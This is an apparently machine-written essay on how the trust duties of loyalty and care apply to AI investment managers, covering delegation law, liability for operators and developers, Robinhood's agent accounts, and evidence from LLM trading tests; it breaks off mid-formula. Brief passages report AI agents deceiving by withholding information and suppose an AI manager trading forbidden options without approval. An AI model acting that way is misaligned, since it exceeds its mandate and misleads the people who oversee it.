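# Fiduciary duties of loyalty and care applied to superhuman AI asset managers

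## Trusts, fiduciary duties and managers abler than the owner

A fiduciary is someone whom the law requires to act for another person's benefit because they hold power over that person's affairs. Trustees, guardians, lawyers and company directors are fiduciaries, and investment advisers are too under US federal law. All of them owe a duty of loyalty, which forbids them from using their position for their own benefit, and a duty of care, which requires them to do the job with skill and attention. The law developed around human fiduciaries who knew more than the people they served, but whose work another professional could still check. This may not hold for AI systems that choose investments and place trades, because the owner might not be able to find any human who can check their reasoning.

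### The trust and its parties

A trust separates the ownership of property from the benefit of it. The settlor, who sets up the trust, transfers money, shares or land to a trustee, who becomes the legal owner and holds the property for a beneficiary. The trustee signs the contracts, pays the tax and decides how to invest, within the settlor's instructions in the trust deed. Depending on those instructions, the beneficiary may receive the income, the capital or both. Settlors often create trusts because the beneficiary is too young or too ill to handle money, so trust law has never been able to rely on beneficiaries to monitor the trustee.

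A family trust might hold $10 million for a beneficiary who has no training in finance and could not tell a good portfolio from a bad one by reading a statement. The trustee is conscientious and can follow a set of accounts but does not invest for a living, so either someone else picks the investments or the trustee buys something that needs no picking.

Older trust law expected trustees to do the investing themselves. American law dropped that rule in stages between the 1960s and the 1990s. The *Uniform Trust Code* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 2000), a model statute that states adopt with their own changes, lets a trustee delegate a function if a prudent trustee with similar skills might do the same. The trustee must take care in choosing the agent, setting the scope and terms of the job, and reviewing the agent's work from time to time. That wording comes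 from a 1994 model act on trust investing.

The trustee in the example is considering an AI manager, an AI system that chooses and makes investments without a person approving each one. The operator is the firm that runs the system and sells the service; a different firm may have trained the underlying model. The trustee and the operator would agree on a mandate, the written terms that set out what the manager may invest in and within what limits.

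The cheap alternative is an index fund, which holds the securities in a published list, such as the S&P 500 list of large American companies, and so leaves its manager almost nothing to decide. Anyone can check the fund by comparing its return with the index's. On $10 million, a gap of a tenth of a percentage point is worth $10,000 a year. *Investment Advisers' Fiduciary Duties*, a 2020 law-firm memorandum by Caiazza, Rosenblum and Sartain, treats it as long established that index funds outperform funds that try to beat them, and adds that funds using AI had not outperformed the S&P 500 either. Most people who trade individual stocks lose money or underperform, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood's AI Agents Won't Help You Beat the Market* (2026). These records cover human traders and earlier software, so they are weak evidence about a far abler manager, but they are still a good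 reason to put the burden of proof on the manager.

### Loyalty and care

The duty of loyalty requires a fiduciary to act for the beneficiary, not for herself or a third party. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a trustee must administer the trust "solely in the interests of the beneficiaries". A trustee who sells the trust's lake house to her own brother for less than it would fetch on the open market breaches this duty, even if she runs the sale efficiently. The duty covers conflicts of interest as well as outright taking. A fiduciary with a conflict may ask for the beneficiary's consent, but must first disclose the facts fully and fairly. Sitkoff (2014), in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, explains that this requirement is meant to push the fiduciary either to avoid the conflict or to disclose it so that the beneficiary can make an informed decision.

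The duty of care requires a fiduciary to act with the skill, diligence and caution that the role demands. A trustee who lets a house's fire insurance lapse because they didn't open the renewal notice breaches this duty, even if the trustee gains nothing. The test is objective, so a court compares the trustee with a reasonable or prudent person in like circumstances, and good intentions are no defence. If the fiduciary has special skills, the court compares them with a prudent person who has those skills too. In investing, courts apply the duty through the prudent investor rule, assessing decisions in the context of the whole portfolio and the facts available at the time. The special-skills test fits a very able AI manager badly, because no prudent person has its skills.

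### Why the law imposes these duties

Economists call the situation behind these duties an agency problem: a principal engages an agent to make decisions that affect the principal's welfare and that the principal cannot fully observe. In this sense, the trustee of the $10 million trust is the beneficiary's agent, and the operator would be the agent of the trustee, who acts for the trust. Sitkoff considers the obvious remedies and finds each inadequate.

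The trustee cannot write instructions for every case, because nobody can foresee every case and writing down even the foreseeable ones costs too much. A list detailed enough to remove the manager's discretion would also remove the reason for hiring it. For example, a rule against putting more than 5 percent of the money into any one company would prevent a reckless large bet, but it would also prevent a large bet that would have been right.

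Monitoring the manager works no better. People usually hire an expert because they lack the expert's skill, and without that skill they can't tell whether the expert is serving them well. This step in Sitkoff's argument applies most strongly to an AI manager, because monitoring gets harder as the manager becomes more skilled.

It is hard to judge an agent by results because luck affects them too. When a house does not sell, the estate agent may have been lazy, the owner may have asked too much or the market may have slumped, and the owner can seldom find out which. Incentive pay helps up to a point. Sitkoff describes an estate agent on a 5 percent commission who could raise the price of a house by $1,000 with $100 of extra effort. The agent would make that effort if they owned the house, but when working for someone else they would earn only $50 from it and end up $50 worse off. Similarly,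 if an operator charges, say, 0.5 percent of assets a year, research that costs it $500 and adds $10,000 to the trust brings in only another $50 in fees that year.

Fiduciary law instead gives the agent broad discretion to act at once, and afterwards the principal may ask a court whether the act served the principal's interests. Loyalty and care are deliberately general standards, so a court can apply them to cases the parties did not provide for, asking in effect what they would have agreed if they had foreseen the case. Courts and legislatures have added narrower rules for recurring situations. For example, a trustee must keep adequate records and must not mix trust property with other property. A fiduciary who finds a way around the narrower rules is still bound by the general standards. Sitkoff sees deterrence as the core of the scheme, because the prospect of liability keeps the agent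 faithful.

Fiduciary duties are stricter when the principal is more exposed. Trust law is generally stricter than corporate law because a shareholder who dislikes a company's directors can sell the shares, while the beneficiary of a family trust usually cannot leave and may find a professional trustee hard to replace. Courts also impose fiduciary duties outside the established categories. Sitkoff cites *Burdett v. Miller* (1992), in which a US appeals court held that an investment adviser was a fiduciary, partly because he claimed expert knowledge and the client could not monitor how he used it.

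Fiduciary law already deals with managers who are more skilled than the owner, and this gap in skill is one of the reasons it exists. But the law depends on someone being able to review a decision later and tell whether the fiduciary made it faithfully and with care.

### What delegation costs

Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the standard account of these difficulties in 1976. They defined agency costs as the sum of the principal's monitoring expenditures, the agent's bonding expenditures and the residual loss, according to TheoryHub, an online catalogue of academic theories.

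Monitoring is what the trustee spends on checking, including an outside reviewer, data and the trustee's own time. Bonding is what the operator spends to make its good behaviour credible, such as insurance that covers clients' losses or an independent audit of its systems. Residual loss is how much less the trust gets, despite both, than it would have got from an equally able manager whose interests exactly matched the beneficiary's. With invented figures of $20,000 for monitoring, $10,000 for bonding and $30,000 for residual loss, agency costs total $60,000 a year, or 0.6 percent of the trust.

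These costs set the hurdle that an AI manager has to clear. Let G be the yearly gain over the index fund that a perfectly faithful manager of the same ability would bring. Let F be the extra fee, leaving aside whatever the operator charges for its guarantees, and let M, B and R stand for monitoring, bonding and residual loss. If the index fund's own agency costs are small enough to ignore, hiring the manager pays only when

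G > F + M + B + R

With an extra fee of 0.5 percent, or $50,000, the manager must beat the fund by more than $110,000 a year before the beneficiary gains anything. The trustee can find most of these costs on an invoice or a timesheet. R is not recorded anywhere, because measuring it would require knowing what a perfectly faithful manager would have done. Spending more on M usually reduces R, and a sensible trustee stops when another dollar of checking would save less than a dollar of loss. That point depends on how much the trustee can discover with each dollar spent on checking.

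### What "superhuman" means

Here, a superhuman manager is one more capable than the owner and any human expert the owner could hire. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the manager and whoever has to check it.

Speed alone does not make a manager superhuman. A program can rebalance ten thousand accounts much faster than an accountant can, but an accountant with enough time could redo any of its sums and find any mistake, so more time and money would close the gap.

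A lay person who cannot judge a professional's work can rely on someone roughly as able as that professional. Patients get second opinions, trustees pay one investment consultant to review another, and courts hear expert witnesses. No such reviewer can be found when the manager is abler than every available human. Adding reviewers helps little if none of them can follow the manager's reasoning, and the only other possible reviewers are AI systems, which somebody has to check in turn.

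The gap in ability between manager and owner may vary by task. A manager might price bonds far better than any human specialist but be worse than the trustee at knowing that the beneficiary will want cash for a house next spring. A large gap also does not guarantee a large profit, because the manager competes with everyone else in the market, and some of them may be using equally able managers.

### Three senses in which a duty can bind

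A duty can bind a manager in law, in motive or by enforcement. It binds in law if it legally applies to the manager or to someone responsible for the manager. It binds in motive if the manager makes decisions in order to serve the beneficiary's interest. It binds by enforcement if other people find and remedy breaches.

Legal duty, enforcement and the motive to honour the duty often occur without one another. A trustee who skims small sums from an account that nobody audits has a legal duty, but neither enforcement nor his own motives make him keep it. Sitkoff raises a similar case, in which a cunning fiduciary reckons that the principal may never discover a secret profit, and points to punitive damages as the law's movement towards an answer. An operator that cares nothing for its clients but fears its auditor is constrained by law and enforcement alone. A teenager who faithfully minds a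 younger brother's birthday money acts from a sense of duty, though no court will ever enforce it.

Scholars disagree about how much motive matters to loyalty. If the law's core purpose is deterrence, a fiduciary who behaves well out of fear has done what the law requires. Galoob and Leib, in *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out*, hold that loyalty depends at least in part on how the fiduciary deliberates and how that deliberation connects to action. They add that a fiduciary whose commitment to the beneficiary is too flimsy has failed in the duty. When a competent auditor checks a human trustee, the dispute can seem academic, because the beneficiary gets the same good conduct whatever the motive. The dispute matters more in practice as the manager's conduct becomes harder to check. Fear of liability depends on the chance of detection, so as the manager's abilities outgrow those of the people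 checking it, enforcement weakens and the beneficiary is left relying on the manager's motives, which outsiders are poorly placed to see.

### Practice in 2026

Ordinary investors can already hand their trading to an AI. On 27 May 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents they choose to a dedicated account, at first for shares only. The agent can reach only the money in that account, and the customer can disconnect it at any time. Robinhood's terms (2026) are very different from trust law. The broker does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and the customer assumes all risk for the agents' orders. Robinhood also warned that AI-driven strategies may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time.

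On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its own app, "coming soon" to eligible US customers. By then customers had opened more than 150,000 accounts for agents, and agents were using the broker's tools almost 30 million times a day, or nearly 200 times per account. Not every tool use is a trade, but this is already more activity than most people would review every evening. By default, customers must approve each trade a built-in agent proposes. If a customer turns this setting off, the agent can trade without approval and is then an AI manager in the full sense.

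Roberts reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026) that other firms, including eToro, Public and Coinbase, also let users connect agents. He found it unclear who would be liable if something went wrong. Members of Congress had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission the same question in June, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026). According to Roberts, Robinhood holds that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that a customer who acts on an agent's suggestion is much like one who asked the internet or a friend. An investment adviser who used the same model to run clients' accounts could not make that argument. Caiazza and colleagues concluded that the adviser is responsible for every decision its AI program makes and must actively monitor it.

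Someone trading her own savings may decide that the broker's terms are acceptable, but the trustee of the $10 million trust holds the money for somebody else and would still owe that person loyalty and care after accepting the terms.

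## Deciding who owes the duties: the trustee, the firm or the AI

When a trustee hires an AI manager, the operator may owe the beneficiary loyalty and care as well as the trustee, and the developer may owe duties of its own. Some legal scholars would add the AI itself. Who owes these duties determines whom the beneficiary can sue when a trade goes wrong, and so who has a reason to prevent it.

### The AI as trustee

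Only a legal person can owe a legal duty. A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and duties, usually including the right to own property and the capacity to sue. People and companies are legal persons and software is not, but the law has treated other objects as legal persons before. *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (Solum, 1992) gives the examples of Roman temples, medieval church buildings and a Hindu family idol that had its own lawyer in a custody dispute.

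Solum imagined an AI becoming a trustee in three stages. At first, a program places trades, pays beneficiaries and files tax returns for many simple trusts, while a human trustee makes the final investment decisions and reviews the program's work. In the second stage, programs invest better than people, and settlors begin telling trustees to follow the program's advice because trusts whose trustees overrule it generally do worse. One person can then be trustee of tens of thousands of trusts and spend almost no time on any of them. Finally, a settlor who wants to save the human's fee, or who fears embezzlement, names the program as trustee. A trustee who hands the investing to an AI manager in 2026 is at about the second stage.

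Solum took two objections to the last step seriously. One is that nobody could hold an AI responsible, since it has no money to pay compensation and cannot go to prison. He replied that the AI could carry insurance, perhaps at a lower premium than a human trustee would pay. Insurers may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, so the question of punishment remains. If punishment is meant to deter, Solum argued, the AI would not need it, because the program he had in mind could not steal. He was less sure how to answer if punishment is meant to give wrongdoers what they deserve or to teach the public a lesson. But companies can serve as trustees even though they can commit crimes and cannot be imprisoned.

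The insurance reply still works for honest mistakes, but the reply about deterrence is weaker now. It assumed a program built only to carry out the trust's purposes, and Solum conceded in a footnote that a sufficiently complex AI might commit a crime on its own initiative, for instance by trading on inside information from other AIs. Kolt (2026) reports in *Governing AI Agents* that AI agents can already deceive people, including by strategically withholding information, and doubts that financial penalties would change their behavior.

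The other objection is that a trustee needs judgment as well as rules. In Solum's example, a trust deed tells the trustee to buy Imperial Russian bonds, and then there is a revolution in Russia. A trustee may also have to decide whether to settle a lawsuit, or whether to give one beneficiary more income when that would reduce the capital another will inherit. Solum suggested drafting the deed so that such choices seldom arise, or having a human take over when they do. He also pointed out that human trustees often handle litigation badly. But American law had no category of limited trustee, so an AI would have to be competent to run trusts in general, including difficult ones.

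This second objection concerned machines less able than people. It is much weaker against a superhuman investor, though it may still apply to tasks the AI does poorly, such as understanding a family. Greater ability does not answer the first objection, because an AI trustee with no assets still could not repay a loss.

Solum argued that when an AI runs a trust and a human stands by to take over in an emergency, the AI is the real trustee. He compared the AI to a friend of the settlor who agrees to run a simple trust and to hand it to somebody else if litigation starts. If no litigation comes, the friend was the trustee all along. A settlor who wants a human to answer for the AI's trades would therefore have to make that person the trustee from the start.

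### Why present law says no

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is an influential summary of American judge-made law on people who act for others. It states in a comment to section 1.04 that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and that programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt notes that the words "at present" leave room for change, and that the comment cites only one article and omits earlier scholars who disagreed. But section 1.04 also requires an agent to be an individual, organisation, government or other entity with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations, and better technology alone would not give an AI that capacity.

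Several scholars want the law to change. Brown's *AI and trusteeship* summarises and rejects the views of two of them. Reyes thinks an AI could become an acceptable trustee of express trusts (those a settlor sets up deliberately), with human "protectors" to assist it and contract claims to deal with programming errors. Gudkov likens an AI to a "quasi-person" with which people could form fiduciary relationships if they chose.

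*Artificial Fiduciaries*, by Li, makes a similar case for company boards. She would let AIs serve as independent directors alongside humans, with duties of care and loyalty adjusted because they are algorithms. In her view, whether an AI meets the theoretical definition of a fiduciary matters less than whether it can achieve the goals of fiduciary law.

Brown argues that a fiduciary needs legal personality and a human conscience. He illustrates conscience with *Keech v Sandford* (1726), in which a landlord refused to renew a lease for a child beneficiary and the trustee took the lease for himself. The court made the trustee account to the child for the profit, although the child could never have had the lease. Brown also doubts that an AI could handle the nuances of fairness. In a 1987 English case, the heir to 46/80 of the shares in a hotel company asked the trustee to transfer them. The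 court required a sale on the open market instead, because that block carried control of the company and so was worth more than 46/80 of the total.

The argument from personality is sound as a statement of current law. The argument from ability is weaker, because the hotel case depended on a point about valuation that a capable AI could well spot. The argument from conscience is hard to reconcile with English courts' acceptance of banks' trust companies as trustees, since those companies have no conscience of their own. Brown himself cites a 1980 case about one when discussing the higher standard of care that professionals owe.

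A trust company does have people who act for it. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan argues that non-human legal persons, from Roman corporations to rivers, have always acted through human officeholders, whom courts can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI trustee would act without any such person, and Rajagopalan concludes that making AIs legal persons is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing them. In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay reach the compatible conclusion that attributing an AI's conduct to people or firms achieves the practical aims of those who advocate AI personhood.

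The strongest case for personhood depends on self-aware AI, which may not exist yet. Rhee (2025) argues in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* that the law could let such an AI serve as a director or manager in its own right, but that this would be desirable only if the AI created more value in that role than as a tool. The change could easily leave beneficiaries worse off, because an operator facing a claim could argue that the AI was responsible, and the AI's only asset might be an insurance policy.

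### The trustee, and whether an AI can be a delegate

An AI that cannot be a trustee might still be a trustee's delegate, and proper delegation can move liability away from the trustee. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, the 1994 model act that supplied the Uniform Trust Code's wording on delegation, calls the delegate an "agent".

Palkowski, in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, concludes that an AI can probably be an agent under the act, which never defines "agent". Forty-four states and the District of Columbia have adopted versions of the act, and Palkowski found no statute that categorically bars an AI from the role. American courts have also focused on how the trustee delegated and paid little attention to who the agent was, as an Ohio appeals court did in *O'Neill v. O'Neill* (2006). In *In re Estate of Cooper* (2005), a Pennsylvania court held that fiduciaries who delegate properly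 are not responsible for the agent's investment decisions.

But the act also requires the agent to use reasonable care. The trustee escapes liability because someone else has taken on a duty to the trust. If the agent is software, the trustee escapes liability and nobody else owes that duty. A court would probably avoid a reading that left the beneficiary with no one to sue. Palkowski's own conclusion calls the AI a "delegated tool", which can't take on liability.

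English law appears more restrictive. Brown reads the Trustee Act 2000 as letting trustees delegate only to legal persons, who can bear responsibility. An AI may do operational work, such as keeping records or calculating what each beneficiary is due, but humans must make discretionary decisions. He adds that an AI's output is not the "proper advice" that the Act requires trustees to obtain when investing, because the adviser needs a licence. On this reading, an English trustee who lets an AI trade without approval remains accountable for everything it buys.

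Solum's third analysis, also in a footnote, is that a trustee who follows a program's advice is using an instrument, like a calculator, rather than delegating to another person. If the settlor ordered the trustee to follow the program, a court might treat the program as part of the terms of the trust. This analysis would avoid the old rule against delegation, but it would not give the trustee the protection that comes with delegating to an agent who is liable.

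These disagreements shrink if the trustee hires the company that operates the AI. The company is a legal person, so it can be the agent under the American act, and the AI is then its instrument under the *Restatement*. The English Act also allows trustees to appoint agents to manage assets. Brown's objection would then be about how much discretion the company may leave to its software.

The disagreements matter a great deal if the trustee instead subscribes to a general-purpose AI model and connects it to a brokerage account. In that case, no firm has agreed to manage the trust's money, and on Brown's and Solum's accounts every trade is the trustee's own. A trustee who wants to share the liability should therefore have a written agreement in which a named company accepts the job of investing.

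### The operator and the developer

Many legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that firms could escape such rules by using AI programs, which do not have intentions in the way humans do. They propose that courts either presume that an AI intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions or measure its conduct against an objective standard such as reasonable care. The people and companies behind the program would be liable. Replacing a human employee with an AI should not reduce the care a firm owes, and a firm that uses AI for fiduciary work should owe its clients the highest standard of care.

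Ayres and Balkin's approach would help a trustee who suspects disloyalty. Suppose the AI manager keeps buying funds that pay a commission to the firm operating it. The trustee would only have to prove the foreseeable effect of the purchases, not that the AI or anyone at the firm meant to favour the firm.

Ayres and Balkin describe three routes to liability: using an AI, designing or training it, and hosting it for others to use. Separate companies may train a model, adapt it and sell the service, and each company's duties depend on its role. In the family trust, the operator would owe fiduciary duties because it manages the money. The developer would owe something closer to a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product, and a court would weigh the design's risks against its usefulness. A broker that only hosted the AI would have to make it reasonably safe for ordinary use.

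Their phrase "highest care" is less precise than trust law, which compares a fiduciary's skill and diligence with a prudent person's and applies its strictest standard to loyalty. Their scheme is a proposal, but for investment advisers it comes close to the view of Caiazza and colleagues that the adviser is responsible for every decision its program makes.

In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), Marks objects that Ayres and Balkin assume fiduciary standards apply without explaining when they start to. Under his own test, the answer depends on how the firm markets and designs the AI, how the AI presents itself in conversation, and how users rely on it. A chatbot that tells a customer "I'll look after your savings" could create a fiduciary duty with that statement. The duty would fall on the deployer, the firm that put the AI in front of the customer. In the case of the family trust,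 the deployer is the operator.

Marks limits the duty to what the system took on, so a firm whose AI explains bond prices would not become responsible for the customer's whole estate. Within that scope, the firm would owe loyalty, care and confidentiality, and loyalty would rule out self-dealing and kickbacks. He argues that firms should not be able to disclaim these duties in standard terms of service, because they would then profit from trust they had invited but did not have to honour. He thinks courts can apply the test without new legislation. An operator that contracts to run a portfolio at its own discretion should be an easy case. The theory applies less easily to a developer that has never dealt with the trustee.

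When several firms contributed to a harm, Kolt would divide liability by asking how well each could have prevented it and what resources each has to put it right. The relevant facts include who had seen the results of safety tests and who could change the system. A developer that knew its model sometimes ignored limits would bear more of the loss than one that had tested thoroughly and passed on the results. Agency law is a poor guide to this division because a principal's liability often depends on how much control it had over the agent, so an operator could reduce its liability by supervising its AI less.

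Two of Kolt's warnings apply to asset managers. The first is that liability usually extends only to foreseeable harm, and a very capable AI may do things that nobody foresaw. The second concerns agency law, which, like trust law, holds people with special skills to a higher standard. If courts likewise held specialist AIs to a higher standard than general ones, large developers might refuse to build investment models and leave that work to smaller firms with less money for safety.

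### Brokers and the SEC

Brokers that let customers connect their own AI agents have tried to stay out of this chain. On 23 June 2026, seven House Democrats wrote about the practice to Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their letter (Rep. Foster's office, 2026) describes disclaimers like Robinhood's, in which brokers also decline to guarantee that an agent's output is accurate, complete or suitable, and warn that agents may misinterpret instructions, act on outdated information and behave unexpectedly. According to the letter, the developers of these agents have so far operated largely outside securities regulation.

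In the letter, the members put 13 questions to the SEC and requested written answers by 31 July. Several concern who owes which duties. The members asked what liability developers bear when their agents trade for retail investors, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser. They asked whether a customer's choice of a third-party agent relieves the broker of any of its obligations. They also asked whether agents, or the firms behind them, must act in the user's best interest or take on fiduciary duties.

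Atkins had set out his general position that spring in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, a speech that gave his own views and not the Commission's. He said that "firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and must tell investors how they use those tools. He also said that the SEC would not dictate which models firms use, and he placed AI in a line of inventions that includes the telegraph and the ticker tape.

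This is the instrument view again. It is clear enough for an operator that manages clients' money with an AI, but much less so for a broker whose customer brings an agent from elsewhere, because the broker can say that the customer deployed it. The letter asked the SEC to return to the issues in a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest, which the agency withdrew in 2025. According to Palkowski, the proposal would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts in which their AI put the firm's interests first.

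### A forbidden trade that loses $2 million

Suppose the family trust's deed and the mandate both ban options, which are contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. The AI manager sells options anyway, without any human's approval, and the trust loses $2 million of its $10 million. The beneficiary's claim depends on which view a court takes.

| View of the AI | Who answers for the $2 million | Main obstacle |
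|---|---|---|
| A fiduciary in its own right (Reyes, Gudkov, Li) | The AI, through its insurance | Courts do not recognise the AI as a legal person, and the insurer may refuse to cover a deliberate breach |
| The trustee's delegate (Palkowski) | The trustee, if careless in choosing, instructing or reviewing the AI | If the trustee was careful, there may be nobody left to sue |
| The trustee's instrument (Brown) | The trustee | The trustee may be unable to pay |
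| The operator's instrument (Ayres and Balkin) | The operator, and also the trustee if careless | The contract may limit the operator's liability |
| A badly designed product (Ayres and Balkin, Kolt) | The developer, perhaps for a share | The beneficiary must show that the design was unreasonable and the harm foreseeable |

If the trustee hired the operator under a proper agreement, the operator is the natural defendant. Trading a banned investment is the simplest kind of breach to prove, because anyone can compare the trades with the list of banned investments without following the AI's reasoning. The operator might argue that it could not have foreseen the trade, but that would be hard to accept if it could have blocked options on the account at little cost. It could then try to recover some of the money from the developer, and would have a better chance if the developer had seen the model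 break similar limits in testing and had not disclosed it.

The agreement could still limit the claim against the operator. If it capped liability at one year's fees, and those fees were 0.5 percent of assets, the operator would pay only $50,000 of the $2 million loss. Marks would not let standard terms remove fiduciary duties, but a trustee cannot count on a court to agree. The beneficiary could also question whether a prudent trustee would have accepted such a clause.

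The result would be different if the trustee had connected a general-purpose AI to a brokerage account on terms like Robinhood's. The broker would point to its disclaimer, and the developer would say that it never agreed to manage a trust. Ayres and Balkin would still ask whether each had made its product reasonably safe, but the beneficiary would probably pursue the trustee first. The beneficiary never accepted the broker's terms, so the trustee could not use them as a defence and might have to repay the whole $2 million personally.

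## Choosing the manager: evidence of skill and of loyalty

Under section 9 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a trustee who delegates investing must first choose the agent, then set the terms and review the work. To choose an AI manager for the $10 million trust, the trustee needs to find out whether it is likely to beat the index fund by more than it costs, whether it will take account of this particular beneficiary, and whether it will put the beneficiary ahead of its operator.

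Professional advisers face similar questions. Randall (2026), in *SEC scrutiny pushes advisors to vet AI tools before examiners ask*, reports that the SEC announced on 23 October 2026 that its examiners would assess whether firms' use of AI fits their fiduciary duty. He describes nine questions that DeepVest, which sells AI to advisers, suggests asking any vendor. They include whether the tool gives the same answer twice, whether the vendor discloses an error rate and whether the client can export a full record of what the tool did. These questions are sensible, but none is about whether the tool beats an index fund or who else pays the vendor.

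### Live trading records

Most AI managers that researchers have tested are built on large language models (LLMs), general-purpose systems trained on text. Software supplies the model with prices and news and places its orders. In Alpha Arena, a contest organised by the AI lab Nof1, six well-known models each started with $10,000 of real money. When the first season ended on 3 November 2025, Qwen3 Max had $12,231 and DeepSeek had $10,489, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The other four had between $4,126 and $5,799, and the combined total had fallen from $60,000 to about $42,300.

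A trustee who hired that season's winner would have regretted it in the next, when, Aigazine reported, the accounts of Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek both fell below $6,000 and a new Grok model came first. Rankings also changed from one market to another. In a live currency-trading test at the University of Hong Kong (HKU), Qwen again did best, gaining 9.9 percent, but DeepSeek lost 15.1 percent. HKU found that the models with the best reasoning scores did not necessarily earn the most, and that neither trading more often nor taking more risk reliably raised returns.

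Some live results are better. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that AI agents often beat buying and holding the same assets. One agent made 39.66 percent on the cryptocurrency ether in one set-up but lost money on bitcoin. No model or agent consistently beat the others across all the assets, so a trustee could not have used the results to pick one.

The largest record comes from a laboratory that runs trading agents for its users. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, followed 3,505 accounts for 21 days in February and March. Each account held a user's own money, which an agent traded among 12 memecoins, a highly speculative kind of cryptocurrency. Only 16.2 percent finished with a profit, although a 2.3 percent fee on every trade made that hard. From June to August the laboratory ran a second group of agents that traded contracts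 on about 100 assets, mostly with pretend money at live prices. By late July this group had lost $217,000, and it would have lost $148,000 even without fees. Over four days in August, its agents closed 41 percent of their trades at a profit, compared with 50 percent for a sample of human retail traders on the same exchange.

The way these agents handled risk should also worry a trustee. The typical agent in the second group borrowed to make its positions five times larger, in both calm and turbulent markets. In 45 percent of decisions to open a position, the agent calculated how far the price could move before the exchange forcibly closed it, then chose the same size as agents that had not calculated this. A trustee reading the agent's explanation would have found signs of caution that had no effect on the trade.

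Barton and colleagues also found that the surrounding software influenced the agents more than the users' written strategies did. The software showed each agent the three assets that had risen most, and the third attracted 1.75 times as many trades as the fourth, which the agents were not shown. When the researchers replayed 416 decisions with leading models from several developers, they found no significant difference in the quality of the models' choices. A trustee should therefore ask for the record of the operator's whole system, because another product built on the same model may behave quite differently.

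A profit may not reflect skill. A manager who holds shares while the whole market rises will make money, and an index fund would have made it more cheaply. Investors call the part of a return that comes from market exposure beta, and the part from the manager's own choices alpha. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) separates the two for LLMs trading large Chinese shares, in a test that limits the models' use of remembered prices. Exposure to the market and to common investing styles explained most of the returns. One model's choice of individual shares added almost nothing, and the other models' choices reduced their returns. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by comparing each decision with random choices from the same day and sector, in US markets that rose, fell slowly and crashed. An operator could run that comparison on its own trades and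 show a trustee the result.

None of these managers performed at a superhuman level, and newer models have replaced most of them, so the results are little guide to what a much more capable manager could earn. But they give a trustee good reason to insist on evidence about the particular system being offered, including a live record long enough to distinguish skill from luck.

### Why a simulated record misleads

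An operator with a new product has little live record to show, so it may offer a backtest, a simulation of how the manager would have traded in the past. Backtests have always overstated how well strategies perform, because a developer can try hundreds and publish the best. An LLM's training text may also describe the period being simulated. A model trained in 2025 that "trades" through 2022 may already have learned that interest rates rose sharply that year and which shares fell.

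*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes a study in which models recalled exact values of stock indexes and economic indicators from before their training cutoff, the date at which their training data ends, but none from after it. The survey also reports that trading agents had Sharpe ratios 51 to 62 percent lower for dates after the cutoff. The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's return above that of cash, divided by the portfolio's volatility. A manager who beat cash by 8 percentage points a year with volatility of 10 points would have a ratio of 0.8, and a 60 percent fall would reduce it to 0.32.

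A small monthly difference in returns can change the trustee's decision. In *MemTrial* (2026), an LLM dividing money between asset classes beat an equal split by 0.08 percentage points a month before its training cutoff and fell short by 0.08 points afterwards. On $10 million, the LLM would earn about $96,000 a year more than the equal split before the cutoff and about $96,000 less after it. The 21 months of data were too few to rule out chance. Hiding the dates did not remove the model's advantage before the cutoff, possibly because it could still recognise a period from its pattern of returns.

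Operators' usual precautions are weaker than they sound. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that giving a model only the news available on each simulated date does not remove what it learned in training. Telling the model to ignore later events has limited effect. A model that fails to recall a price when a tester asks for it may still recall it when asked a different question.

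Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of LLM trading and found that none fully documented how it dealt with model memory. Of the 16 studies to which the problem applied, 11 disclosed nothing about it. In one study, the researchers chose the risk setting that had earned the most during the test. Another study included only companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods, a count nobody could have known when the test period began. Trading costs can also erase much of a result. When other researchers reproduced one system on five shares, its Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after.

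The best simulated evidence covers only dates after the model's knowledge cutoff. Even this evidence is imperfect, because markets may have changed around that date. It is also scarce, because each new version of a model usually has a later cutoff, so an operator that upgrades every few months never builds up much usable history. A trustee should ask for the cutoff date of the exact model in use, its results after that date net of all costs, and the number of versions the operator tried before choosing this one.

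### Whether the advice fits the client

A manager could be good at picking investments and still run the wrong portfolio for a beneficiary who needs cash for a house next spring. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested how much of a client's situation LLMs take into account. They invented 1,000 clients and had four of OpenAI's models build each one a portfolio from 20 products. Age, income, savings and the other facts varied independently, so the researchers could fit a statistical model to the answers and estimate each fact's share of the influence. They then measured how concentrated that influence was:

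FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

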